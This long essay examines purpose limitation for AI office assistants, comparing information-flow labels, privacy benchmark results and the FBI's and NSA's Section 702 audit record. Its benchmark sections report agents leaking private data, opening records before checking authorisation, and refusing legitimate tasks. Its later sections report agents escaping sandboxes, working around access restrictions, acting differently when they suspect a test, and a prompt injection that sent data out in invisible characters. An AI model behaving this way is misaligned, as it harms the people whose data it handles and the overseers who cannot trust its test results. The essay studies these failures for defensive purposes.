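An agent can reveal a secret without copying any of it. Suppose the employee has told everyone that Thursday's meeting will become a video call if anyone on the team is ill. The assistant reads the hospital email and sends out a video link. The message contains nothing from the email, yet everyone who gets it learns that somebody is ill.

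FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent copies or transforms but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would essentially stop the agent from doing anything visible after reading anything secret.

CaMeL does track some choices, but Garby and colleagues found a gap. Their example concerns a bank balance, and the same trick works with the hospital email:

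1. Set "flag" and "ill" to yes. Both are public.
2. If the email mentions a hospital, set "flag" to no.
3. If "flag" is still yes, set "ill" to no.
4. If "ill" is yes, write to the client.

If the email mentions a hospital, step 2 changes "flag" and makes it secret. Step 3 then does nothing, so "ill" remains yes and public. If the email doesn't mention a hospital, step 2 does nothing, and step 3 sets "ill" to no, still public. Either way, "ill" reveals whether the email mentions a hospital but is labeled public, because CaMeL updates a label only when the program changes the variable.

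Garby and colleagues' language would stop at step 2, where a secret decision tries to change a public variable. An observer might still learn something from the fact that the program stopped, and they accept that. *SPA* (2026) also counts the circumstances of a decision. If *pc* is the label of the data that led the program to a certain step, and x₁ to xₙ are the inputs to that step, the step's label is

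pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

where λ(x) is the label of x. The video link would then carry the hospital email's label, and the program would refuse to send it. This closes the leak but makes label creep worse, since every later step inside the decision inherits the label.

Researchers often treat a one-bit leak as tolerable, which it is for a password, because an attacker would need many more bits. But the question of whether a colleague is ill has a one-bit answer, so the same allowance could reveal everything he wanted to keep private.

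### Whose purpose does the policy protect?

These guarantees cover only flows that the policy forbids, and most of the policies are aimed at planted instructions. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests, a tool could send data out if either every recipient was a permitted reader or the decision to send it came from a trusted source. They treat the user as trusted, so an employee could still have the assistant forward the hospital email to the client.

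That is reasonable for protecting an employee from strangers. Purpose limitation also has to restrain the employee, so a firm would need to require the reader check in every case.

FIDES also does not check what the agent tells its own user, which makes sense if users ask only about their own mail. But when the project manager asks why the harbor contract was late, the answer may draw on the purchasing manager's letters to her sister. APPA and SPA do check what the user sees, but with strict labels they would block too much. Any answer the assistant wrote after reading the letters would carry the letters' label, so the project manager could not even learn that nine orders had been held up in purchasing.

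None of these checks would have stopped the assistant from reading the letters. Labels control where data goes after the assistant opens it, so the firm still needs the narrow permissions that limit what the assistant may open.

A list of permitted readers also doesn't specify a purpose. *What does it mean for AI agents to preserve privacy?* gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check the calendar and tell the boss about the week's activities. The calendar includes work on a product release and a meeting with a recruiter. Reader labels block both items if the boss can't read the calendar and allow both if the boss can. Abdelnabi points out that the recruiter meeting is one of the week's activities, so a filter that removes only data unrelated to the task would leave it in.

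A firm could add permitted purposes to each label and combine them in the same way as readers:

P₁ ∩ P₂

An agent could then use a summary of two emails only for a purpose that both emails allow. If the hospital email permitted only "scheduling" and "sick leave records", an assistant running a performance review could not use it or anything derived from it. The program would still depend on the manager to state the purpose honestly.

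### Purpose labels in company databases

Large companies already use purpose labels for data that ordinary programs process. Engineers from Meta, Microsoft and LinkedIn discussed such systems at a privacy conference in 2025. *Automating Purpose Limitation with Meta, Microsoft, and LinkedIn* (Ahuja, Viljoen and colleagues) gives the example of a smart speaker that records voice commands to improve speech recognition. If a product manager wanted to use the recordings to work out household demographics for advertising, automated controls could block the job until users gave new consent.

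Meta calls its version Privacy Aware Infrastructure. As the company has described it, engineers attach a rule to a dataset, and the software tracks the data as programs read it and write results elsewhere. At first the software only logs the flows that would break the rule. For each flow, engineers decide whether to block it, extend the rule to its destination, or record that no restricted data gets there. Enforcement starts once they have dealt with the existing flows.

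This suggests that a company can apply labels across a large system if it controls the code and has enough engineers. It is weaker evidence that the labels stay accurate, because the accounts come from the companies and do not show how often a label is missing or wrong.

An office assistant is also a harder case because almost every request creates a new data flow, whereas a company's nightly advertising job moves the same kinds of data every time and engineers need to review it only once. The assistant's data is harder to label too. A database column of phone numbers can have one label, but a customer file in one of Abdelnabi's examples contains both a mailing address and the fact that the customer survived domestic violence. If someone asks the assistant to confirm the address, a single label on the file must either block the address or allow the rest of the file to be shared with it.

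Reader labels are easier to assign than purpose labels. Costa and colleagues inferred reader labels from each email's sender and recipients, which a mail system already records. An email's header does not state what anyone may use the email for, so a person or a model would have to choose the purpose label. A firm might do better to label whole folders by purpose and individual messages by reader.

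### Which intelligence failures labels would have stopped

Intelligence agencies tag data by the legal authority they collected it under, and generally give only staff trained in that authority's rules access to the raw data. The tag lets a system exclude Section 702 data from a search or apply the right deletion date. The table applies this kind of label, together with the inheritance rule, to failures described in earlier sections.

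| Failure | Would labels have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| The NSA's alert list used thousands of unapproved identifiers (2009) | Yes, if the program had checked each one for a label showing approval |
| FBI staff searched Section 702 data by default | Yes, if the software had left out the labeled data unless they asked for it |
| NSA analysts returned bundles of messages to the store unmarked (2011) | Partly, because a label could have warned the next reader, but only about messages that somebody had examined |
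| The NSA could not separate unlawful phone records from lawful ones (2018) | No, because both arrived from phone companies under the same authority, though labels could have identified the reports that used them |
| MI5 kept data too long in some systems | Only in systems whose software obeyed the labels |
| An FBI analyst searched for 19,000 campaign donors | No, because a permitted user searched properly labeled data for a bad reason |

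A tag does little by itself. The FBI's software could already distinguish Section 702 data from other data, but still searched it by default. Requiring training for access has similar limits, since the FBI's query problems continued after its mandatory training in 2019.

Agents could go a step further than the agencies by labeling the search term as well as the data. CaMeL's interpreter records where every value came from, including the name or address the agent is about to search for. For the turbine engineer, that record would lead back to the foreign officer's message, which is the factual basis for the search. For all 19,000 campaign donors, it would lead back to a list of contributors. A program could detect that none of those names came from an intercepted message and hold the searches until somebody had reviewed the reason for them.

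## How well models keep to a purpose by themselves

Labels and permissions restrain an agent only where someone has set them up. Within those limits, the agent decides what to open and what to repeat. A firm therefore needs to know how often a model misuses data when nothing stops it.

Early tests only asked models about privacy. In ConfAIde (2023), models judged whether sharing a piece of information would meet people's expectations. Abdelnabi notes in a talk that their judgments matched people's less well as the situations became more complicated. PrivacyLens (2024) also had models carry out tasks, and models that could accurately identify sensitive information when asked still overshared during the tasks.

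### Leaks on working websites

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of a shopping site, the discussion site Reddit, and the code-sharing site GitLab. Each of the 246 tasks came with an invented chat, email thread or note containing information the agent needed and private information it didn't. In one task, the agent had to approve a code change after reading a chat that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. Mentioning the absence in its comment on the code counted as a breach. Another model checked the text of every action for such leaks.

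The researchers then added a privacy prompt, which warned the agent about irrelevant private data, listed the sensitive categories and gave worked examples.

| Model | Leaks before | Leaks after | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
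| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

An agent that gives up early has little chance to leak, but giving up early does not explain why some models leaked more often than others. GPT-4o mini completed about as few tasks as Claude but leaked almost five times as often. Most leaks occurred when agents wrote at length. At least one agent leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

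Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they could share the private items, and concluded that such questions often make models look safer than they are. However, their comparison appears to use task-completion scores where it should use privacy scores. With the privacy scores from the paper's main results, the conclusion clearly holds for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the two Llama models behaved better than their answers suggested. A model's answers about privacy are therefore a poor guide to how it behaves.

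### What newer agents disclose

These models are now old, and newer ones complete far more tasks. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents 936 tasks across applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. They counted a breach when any protected fact reached an outside person who should not have it. In one example, a recruiter asks the agent to write a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the agent includes details from a confidential background check.

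The table shows some of the agents. The software that runs the model is in parentheses, because it affected the results too.

| Agent | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenClaw) | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (OpenClaw) | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI Agents SDK) | 45.0% | 54.1% |
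| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google ADK) | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 (OpenClaw) | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google ADK) | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All 12 agents completed more than 93 percent of the tasks, so a firm choosing an assistant by its success rate would learn almost nothing about how well it keeps to a purpose.

The leak rates are much higher than a firm should expect in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues reworded the requests to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which a trial agent had leaked. The trial agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so this selection may also have raised the leak rates of other OpenAI models that share its weaknesses. But the gap between 32.5 and 94.4 percent is too large for that effect to explain.

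Agents were better at protecting facts that look secret. They leaked 17.1 percent of credit card details and 29.4 percent of social security numbers, but 84.7 percent of personal preferences. In the late harbor contract case, an assistant might therefore leave out the purchasing manager's medical treatment but still mention that she had asked for shorter hours.

Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, found an average leak rate of 67.9 percent for 15 agents on deliberately difficult tasks. In one case, a user asked for a short message to a colleague, Nora, about what remained on a to-do list. Claude Opus 4.7 sent Nora all 12 items, including the ones about the plumber and the vet. Opus still had the lowest leak rate in the study, at 13.7 percent. GPT-5.4 was next at 18.8 percent, partly because it refused 42 percent of the tasks.

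Prompting helped a great deal when Goel and Gurevych tested three prompts on Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Without a privacy prompt, the models leaked information in an average of 51.7 percent of the tasks they attempted. A prompt that made them first name the recipient and consider what was appropriate to share with that person cut the rate to 16.2 percent. It also raised the share of outputs with all the necessary information from 63.2 to 86.3 percent. Using a separate model to remove private details from finished drafts also reduced leaks, but that model had no information about the task and cut so much that only 22.5 percent of outputs kept all the necessary information.

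The improvement in usefulness is encouraging because privacy and usefulness often conflict. In *CI-Work* (2026), a test of office agents, models that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more, though the correlation was modest.

### Reading more than the task needs

All these tests measure what an agent reveals, so they would miss one that read far more than it needed but revealed none of the excess.

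In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured what data agents read. For each of 1,182 cases, they decided beforehand which data the task required, and they counted a breach when a tool returned specified private data that the task did not require. In one case, the agent needed two laboratory values and could request either those two fields or the patient's whole record, which included a home address. The standard is strict because it treats data that would only help confirm an answer as unnecessary.

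Claude Sonnet 4 collected unnecessary private data in 52.0 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.2 percent, and GPT-5.1 in 20.6 percent. The smallest Llama model did so in only 6.8 percent, but it completed far fewer tasks. In general, agents that completed more tasks collected more unnecessary data. An instruction to avoid unnecessary data reduced the rate to 36.5 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 11.8 percent for GPT-5.1, which is still more than half the original rate for each model.

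These models date from 2025, but newer ones have a similar problem. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether agents check that they may open a record before opening it. Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient, and company policy forbids opening the recipient's bank details until someone has verified them. To save time, the agent fetches the policy and the bank details together. It then learns that the verification failed and correctly refuses to pay, but it has already read the details.

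Each task has two versions, and the request is almost always the same in both. The agent is authorized in only one, and it can tell which only by looking up a record. An agent therefore can't score well by always refusing or always complying. The table gives results for six of the 11 models. The first column covers the unauthorized versions of the 42 tasks that restrict reading, and the other columns cover the authorized versions of all 100 tasks.

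| Model | Only violation was an improper read | Completed authorized work | Wrongly refused or deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 13.5% | 66.8% | 31.8% |
| GPT 6.2 Sol | 22.2% | 54.3% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 59.0% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 81.7% | 91.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 82.5% | 85.3% | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.9% | 55.8% | 42.8% |

The two Gemini models never took a prohibited action such as making a payment, so a test that checked only for such actions would have rated them perfectly safe. The GPT 6.2 models read much more carefully but refused a lot of legitimate work. Across all 11 models, 78.3 percent of violations were premature reads, and 9.3 percent were bad decisions by an agent that had already gathered enough evidence.

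Zhao and Lin used trial runs to choose these tasks, which probably inflates the rates. They also wrote a separate set of tasks before running any model on it. On the 12 tasks in that set that restrict reading, GPT 6.2 Astra made premature reads in 14 percent of unauthorized runs, Opus 5.5 in 33 percent, Gemini 4 Neon in 36 percent and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro in 67 percent. These estimates are fairer, although they come from few tasks. All four rates are still too high for an assistant with access to personnel files.

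A checklist of about sixty words almost eliminated the premature reads. It named the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm, without revealing whether the request met them. The rate fell to zero for three models and to 2.8 percent for Doubao. The models could evidently apply the rule but had not looked for it before opening the record. The sample was small, and only Doubao's improvement passed the study's strictest statistical test.

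This worked much better than the general instruction in *PrivacyPeek*. The difference suggests that a firm should tell its assistant exactly what to check, but the firm first has to know which rule applies to each task. If it does, it could also have ordinary code block the record until the check is complete, which would be safer.

### A blank in the form

An agent may also search for private data because a form asks for it. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to return a product and gives the agent only the product's name, the purchase date and the reason. When the website asks for something else, a person might leave the field blank, but the agent searches the user's order history and payment records. It may then include other details it found there, especially if the site describes its optional fields as helpful. This can happen without any hidden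 instructions on the website.

Across six models and four kinds of form, agents disclosed unauthorized information at an average rate of about 37 percent. When told to use only authorized sources, they completed just 30 percent of the tasks and still disclosed unauthorized information in 77 percent of those. A check that removed unauthorized content from each field immediately before submission eliminated more than 96 percent of the disclosures without lowering the completion rate further.

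That check protects the user from the website, but the agent has still read the payment records. If the records belonged to a colleague, the firm would also need to prevent the agent from reading them.

### Checking each flow or training the model

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes two methods based on contextual integrity, the theory that information should flow according to the norms of its setting. The first, PrivacyChecker, works while the agent runs and requires no retraining. It prompts the model to list each proposed flow of information, with its sender, recipient, subject, type of data and terms of sharing. The model then decides whether to allow or withhold each item and gives a reason. A firm can add its own rules, such as a ban on sharing phone numbers.

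For the client meeting, the model should withhold the colleague's hospital appointment and pass on only that Thursday is impossible.

On the PrivacyLens benchmark, PrivacyChecker cut the leak rate from 33.1 to 8.3 percent for GPT-4o and from 36.1 to 7.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft reports that the agents could still complete their tasks. Microsoft also tested OpenAI's o3 with live tools, so the agents actually sent emails and edited documents. The comparison prompt below asked the model in general terms to be discreet.

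| Test of o3 | Leaks with general privacy prompt | Leaks with PrivacyChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios, two tools | 17.4% | 7.3% |
| Live tools, two tools | 24.3% | 6.7% |
| Written scenarios, three tools | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Live tools, three tools | 28.6% | 16.7% |

The checker helped less in the more complicated workflows, which are closer to an office assistant's work. It also depends on the model's own judgment, so it doesn't review any flow the model fails to list.

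The second method trains the model. Researchers first prompted models to reason about which details a task needed before answering. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for completing the task with appropriate information and penalizing it for disclosing anything else. Each table cell gives results for the original model, the reasoning prompt and the trained model, in that order. Another model rated helpfulness on a scale up to 3.

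| Model | Leak rate (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9, 28.8, 31.1 | 1.78, 1.17, 1.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.3, 44.8, 33.7 | 1.99, 2.13, 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2, 21.3, 18.5 | 1.05, 1.29, 1.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 52.9, 42.8, 33.9 | 2.37, 2.27, 2.30 |

Training reduced leaks by about a third for three of the models and barely changed their helpfulness. For Mistral, the reasoning prompt protected privacy slightly better than training did but made the model much less helpful. Neither method improved Llama's leak rate. These are small, older models, and the three that improved still leaked in about a third of cases, so the experiment supports using training alongside outside controls but not in place of them.

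### Agents that went outside their limits

An agent may also reach data that somebody tried to keep from it, for example by escaping a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can use. According to Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Anthropic reported fewer sandbox escapes in controlled tests when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

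*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test for sandbox escape, in which an agent gets a routine task and something useful is left outside a weakened sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, although they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did. Reaching outside matters for purpose limitation even if the agent does nothing worse afterward, because it may already have read private data. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, made models reach outside up to 96 percent less often.

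Agents have also crossed such limits on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to get data that required an access token or a fee. Some cases in the report involved US government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Those nine runs are a poor guide to office work because the model, with its usual security safeguards switched off, was asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network.

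Outsiders can also turn an agent against its user through prompt injection. Abdelnabi cites a 2024 demonstration in which a researcher attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial office assistant, to expose the flaw. A planted instruction made the assistant use its tools to find private data and send it out in characters the user could not see.

Keeping to a purpose would help against some of these attacks. In another of Abdelnabi's examples, an attacker sends an email that appears to confirm a budget meeting and asks for the budget figure. An assistant drafting a reply to somebody else has no reason to use that email. But a model that follows planted text can lose track of its task along with its other instructions, so the firm still needs limits that the text cannot change.

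### Seven hundred violations a day

The Justice Department found that 1.4 percent of the FBI's searches about Americans broke a rule in the first year under RISAA. If the assistant at the 1,000-person firm made 50,000 accesses a day and had the same error rate, it would commit

50,000 × 0.014 = 700

violations a day. The FBI had 127 in the whole year. An error rate that is respectable for a few thousand searches can therefore be intolerable for an agent.

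This calculation shows the effect of scale but does not predict how an assistant would behave. The FBI's rate covers searches that an employee had to justify and usually clear with a lawyer, and the violations include typing errors and missing approvals. Counting only the 18 searches that lacked enough facts would give about 99 violations a day at the firm.

The agent tests measure the share of tempting tasks in which an agent read or revealed at least one thing it should not have. A single task can involve dozens of accesses, and most office tasks are not designed to cause a leak, so Opus 5's 32.5 percent does not imply 1,625 leaks across the firm's 5,000 daily tasks. The firm needs to know how often, per ordinary access, an agent opens or sends something the task did not require, and neither the FBI's audits nor these benchmarks measure that.

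The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. If each of *n* accesses goes wrong independently with probability *p*, the daily total has a standard deviation, or typical distance from its average, of

√(n · p · (1 − p)) = √(50,000 × 0.014 × 0.986) ≈ 26

so nearly every day would bring between 620 and 780 violations. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistake in the same circumstances. If the errors in any two accesses have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation becomes

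√(n · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1) · ρ))

With a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 588. The average is still 700, but a day with 1,500 violations would no longer be surprising.

Suppose the model wrongly treats any message marked "for information" as safe to forward. An analyst with that habit would mishandle only the messages they received. But if the personnel department marked its sick-leave notices that way, every copy of the assistant could forward them on the same morning. The error would also harm the same employees each time, because it depends on how their messages are marked.

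An advantage of a shared error is that the firm can correct every copy of the model at once after finding it. Some of the FBI's errors were also shared, because its old default setting and its lenient reading of the query standard led many people to make the same mistake.

### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, so its test results could be misleading. The worry is reasonable for current models. Anthropic's reviewers used tools that read a model's internal state and rated how much awareness of a test had shaped its choices. They found evidence that this awareness had influenced a concrete choice or action in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The forum user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate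 of how this changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

This is a serious objection to relying on a good result such as Mythos 5.2's smaller number of sandbox escapes. If the model recognized those tests as traps, it might be less careful in an office where it found a real password. The objection weakens the evidence of leaks in the privacy tests much less. If those agents were being more careful because they recognized a test and still overshared, they might overshare more in ordinary use on equally tempting tasks.

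A model can also be less careful when it suspects a test, because it has less reason to leave alone a database it believes is fake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

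A firm can get better evidence from ordinary work. It could pick 500 finished tasks at random and have reviewers count the messages the assistant opened or passed on unnecessarily. It could then give the assistant the same requests in a test copy of the mailbox. If the assistant opened twice as many unnecessary messages in real use, the firm would know that its tests understated the problem.

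## Logs, audits and who finds the violations

Reviewers who check an assistant's finished tasks can count only the violations its records show, and they need someone to give them those records. The same is true of the FBI's auditors. In the first year under RISAA, NSD's reviews found 127 noncompliant searches about Americans, and FBI field offices reported four more, three of them typing errors, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. The comparison is a little unfair to FBI staff, who have less reason to report a mistake that NSD will soon see in a log. Even so, an overseer who relied on self-reports would probably have learned of very few violations.

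### How the auditors work

Before RISAA, NSD read searches from a selection of field offices each year, generally about 90 days' worth from each. It gave priority to large offices and reviewed some small ones only every four years, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Under RISAA, a lawyer approves every search that FBI staff label as being about an American before they run it, and NSD and the FBI's own auditors each check it afterward.

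NSD's check works as follows:

1. Each week NSD gets logs of searches from the two FBI systems that hold Section 702 data. It has no access of its own to either system.
2. An NSD reviewer reads the search term, the date, the user's name and the written reason.
3. If something is missing, NSD looks at a worksheet that the FBI's auditors keep, and then emails the user or the office's lawyer.
4. If NSD decides that the search broke a rule, it consults the FBI's lawyers and notifies the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) in writing. The court's Rule 13(b) requires the government to disclose every violation it discovers.

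NSD still relies on samples and field visits to check searches that staff label as being about foreigners. It planned to review the four largest offices every other year and the rest every three or four years, but told the inspector general that staffing might change this schedule. On these visits, its lawyers question users and watch them work, which is how the lawyers noticed the participants filter.

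The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, created in 2020, reviews the same weekly searches about Americans. It also checks details that matter only to the FBI, such as whether the user filed the approval form on time. Its staff come from fields such as accounting and information technology, and it has no lawyers of its own. NSD witnesses thought it lacked the expertise to decide alone what the government must report to the court.

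### Searches with the wrong label

NSD's full audit covers only searches that someone has labeled as being about an American. If a user marks an American's email address as a foreigner's, the search drops out of the audit, and the software doesn't prompt the user for a written reason or a lawyer's approval. In reviews of 18 field offices and one headquarters division after RISAA, NSD found 64 searches mislabeled this way, 57 of which had no approval.

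Most of these errors look innocent. One user who relied on outdated guidance made 37 of the 66 that NSD found in its field-office and FBI-wide reviews that year. But a false label also saves work. The inspector general describes an employee who marked an American as a foreigner to read the results without writing a reason, although the search met the query standard. The FBI now requires the reason before the search rather than after, but an employee could presumably still avoid the prompt by using a false label.

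The opposite mistake, marking a foreigner as an American, wastes some time but hides nothing from the auditors. This suggests that an office assistant should, by default, label any search that might single out a person as one that does, and let a reviewer remove the label later.

### What a sample can catch

Auditors have to read some of the searches labeled as foreign to find the mislabeled ones. NSD took a random sample of 498 from May and June 2024, covering 45 field offices and seven headquarters units. Four broke the rules. Two were really about Americans, one contained a typing error, and one was an attempt to find and remove spam, a type of search the court has since allowed.

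The violation rate in the sample is 4/498, or 0.8 percent. With so few violations, the true rate could be quite different. A standard 95 percent range for a sample of *n* searches with an observed rate *p* is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *z* is 1.96. For NSD's sample this gives 0.3 to 2.0 percent. Of every 10,000 searches labeled as foreign, then, somewhere between about 30 and 200 probably broke a rule. For the two mislabeled searches alone, the rate is 0.4 percent and the range is 0.1 to 1.5 percent.

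The formula assumes that violations occur independently, but at the FBI they often don't. In the field reviews, one user's spam searches accounted for 43 of the 149 violations among 10,667 searches labeled as foreign. The oversight board's staff report that the FBI's overall violation rate from December 2023 to May 2024 was 5.29 percent, but would have been 1.61 percent without one analyst who had misunderstood the rules. The result of a sample can therefore depend heavily on whether it includes a single person's searches.

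Estimating a rate is also much easier than catching a rare violation. Suppose a log contains ten violations and an auditor reads a random 2 percent of it. Each violation has a 98 percent chance of escaping, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

More than four times out of five, the auditor would find nothing and might report that there were no violations. Raising the chance of finding at least one to 95 percent would take a sample of about 26 percent. At the firm whose assistant makes 50,000 tool calls a day, that means reading 13,000 of them instead of 1,000. The smaller sample would be adequate for a common problem, since it should turn up about 14 violations if there were 700 a day.

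These figures assume that every violation leaves a record. If only a share *r* does, and the auditor reads a share *s* of the log, the chance of catching at least one of *k* violations is

1 − (1 − r · s)ᵏ

When *r* is zero, the result is zero for any *s*, even if the auditor reads the whole log. The participants filter had been part of the FBI's system since 2014, according to the board's staff, and the system did not record its use, so for about ten years no audit of the query logs could have found an improper use of it.

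A firm can find unlogged activity only by checking a source other than the log. It could compare the assistant's log with the mail server's record of delivered messages. If the server delivered 3,000 messages for the late harbor contract and the assistant's log lists 600, the firm needs an explanation for the other 2,400.

A second audit of the same log can help in a different way, by showing roughly how many recorded violations both auditors missed. Suppose one auditor finds 100 violations, another finds 80, and 60 are on both lists. The second auditor caught 60 percent of the first one's cases, so 80 is probably about 60 percent of the total:

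100 × 80 / 60 ≈ 133

Together they found 120, which leaves about 13 undiscovered. The true number would be higher if both auditors tended to overlook the same things.

This calculation requires NSD and the FBI's auditors to work separately, but they share notes. The inspector general found it would often be hard to tell which of them had spotted a violation. He considered the double audit largely redundant and wanted the FBI's auditors to concentrate on what NSD doesn't cover. That would save effort, and users would have fewer questions to answer. But keeping separate lists of violations for one month a year would give the FBI an estimate of how many go undetected, which it doesn't have now.

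### What the NSA disclosed late

The court depends on what others tell it even more than NSD does. *FISA Violations*, a summary of problems in the program, notes that the FISC has no independent way to verify compliance. The most serious known consequence came in 2016.

The NSA's "upstream" data was internet traffic it copied in transit, including "abouts" communications, which merely mentioned a target. From 2011, the agency's rules banned analysts from searching this data for known Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court relied substantially on the ban when it approved the collection.

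In September 2016, the government asked the court to renew the program, and the court held a hearing on October 4. Nobody mentioned that the NSA's own reviewers had found many searches that broke the ban. The government told the court about the searches on October 24 and followed up in writing on October 26, the day the court's ruling was due. At a hearing that day, the court blamed an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA and called the matter "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue".

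*ODNI's Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications* gives a gentler account, in which officials learned more in October about incidents they had already reported. Both accounts can be true, because the court knew of some improper searches but not how common they were. But the NSA inspector general's compliance report published alongside the opinion is dated January 7, 2016. If this is the study the court described, as seems likely, its finding was almost nine months old at the first hearing.

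That study covered only three months of 2015, some of the NSA's systems, and one group of Americans' identifiers. Other reviews suggested that the problem was widespread in every period they examined. The NSA mainly blamed human error, but some of its search tools included upstream data unless the analyst opted out. The FBI's systems had the same flaw.

The agency also struggled to determine where the searches took place. Its reviews had left out systems that did not connect to its query audit system. In March 2017, five months after the first disclosure, it was still trying to identify every system that held upstream data and every tool that could search it. The following month it reported that it had mislabeled some upstream messages as coming from internet companies, so analysts had probably searched those improperly as well.

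The court twice postponed its decision, and surveillance continued under the previous year's approval. In March 2017 the government went further and proposed that the NSA stop "abouts" collection and destroy the raw upstream data it already held, though it would keep some records derived from that data. The court approved the new rules on April 26. It also lifted the ban on searching upstream data for Americans, since the remaining messages would all be to or from a target.

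This is one of the best results in the intelligence record. The court withheld approval, which led the NSA to give up a form of collection that had caused problems for years. A longer training course would have achieved less. But the court could act only because the government eventually told it about the searches. According to ODNI, the court's approval of the agencies' procedures still rested "in large measure" on oversight by the Justice Department and ODNI.

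### Fewer overseers and a missing ruling

Several of the bodies that check the FBI became weaker in 2025. The national security unit of the Office of Internal Auditing was already short of staff, with three FBI employees, three contractors and more than a dozen empty posts. A hiring freeze in January stopped it from filling them. In March, staff learned that the office would become part of the FBI's Inspection Division and lose its assistant director, who resigned the next month.

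It is not clear how much difference this made. The oversight board's staff reported in April 2026 that the office had the same function as before and a team of seven auditors. The inspector general said the changes came too late in his review for him to judge them. But a more junior chief will find it harder to argue with the rest of the FBI. The office also needed time to cover the searches it was already responsible for auditing, since it got no logs from the smaller of the two search systems until March 2025.

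The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members. It had authorized its latest study of Section 702 a month earlier. Its staff finished the study, but there was no longer a board to debate their conclusions or publish a dissent. The staff also found that the FBI could not show how the opt-in setting had affected searches about foreigners, because it had shut down a critical system and lost personnel.

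The legal duty to audit every FBI search about an American ended no later than April 20, 2026. The inspector general urged NSD to continue the audits anyway, and the FBI replied that it would keep working with NSD to review every search. That commitment is encouraging, but it would be easier to abandon than a statutory duty if money were short.

The public also has less information. The court's ruling of March 17, 2026, which reportedly criticizes search filters like the FBI's, was due for release within 180 days, by September 13. *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (VPNLab.io, 2026), which draws on WIRED's reporting, describes a letter in which Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General until November 6 to explain the delay and name the officials responsible. The ruling was 72 days late when EPIC sued,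 according to PPC Land's *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*.

Earlier practice makes the delay harder to excuse. ODNI published the critical April 2017 opinion the following month, and the March 2025 opinion 178 days after the court issued it. EPIC argues that access matters more than usual now because the 2026 order is the only legal document allowing the program to continue while Congress considers whether to restore it.

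### What an agent's log should hold

A firm can give its auditors a much fuller record than NSD gets. The table compares the two records for the late harbor contract, where the assistant searched for a purchasing manager the request had not named.

| An auditor's question | FBI query log | Complete agent log |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the information? | The user's name | The project manager, with the exact request |
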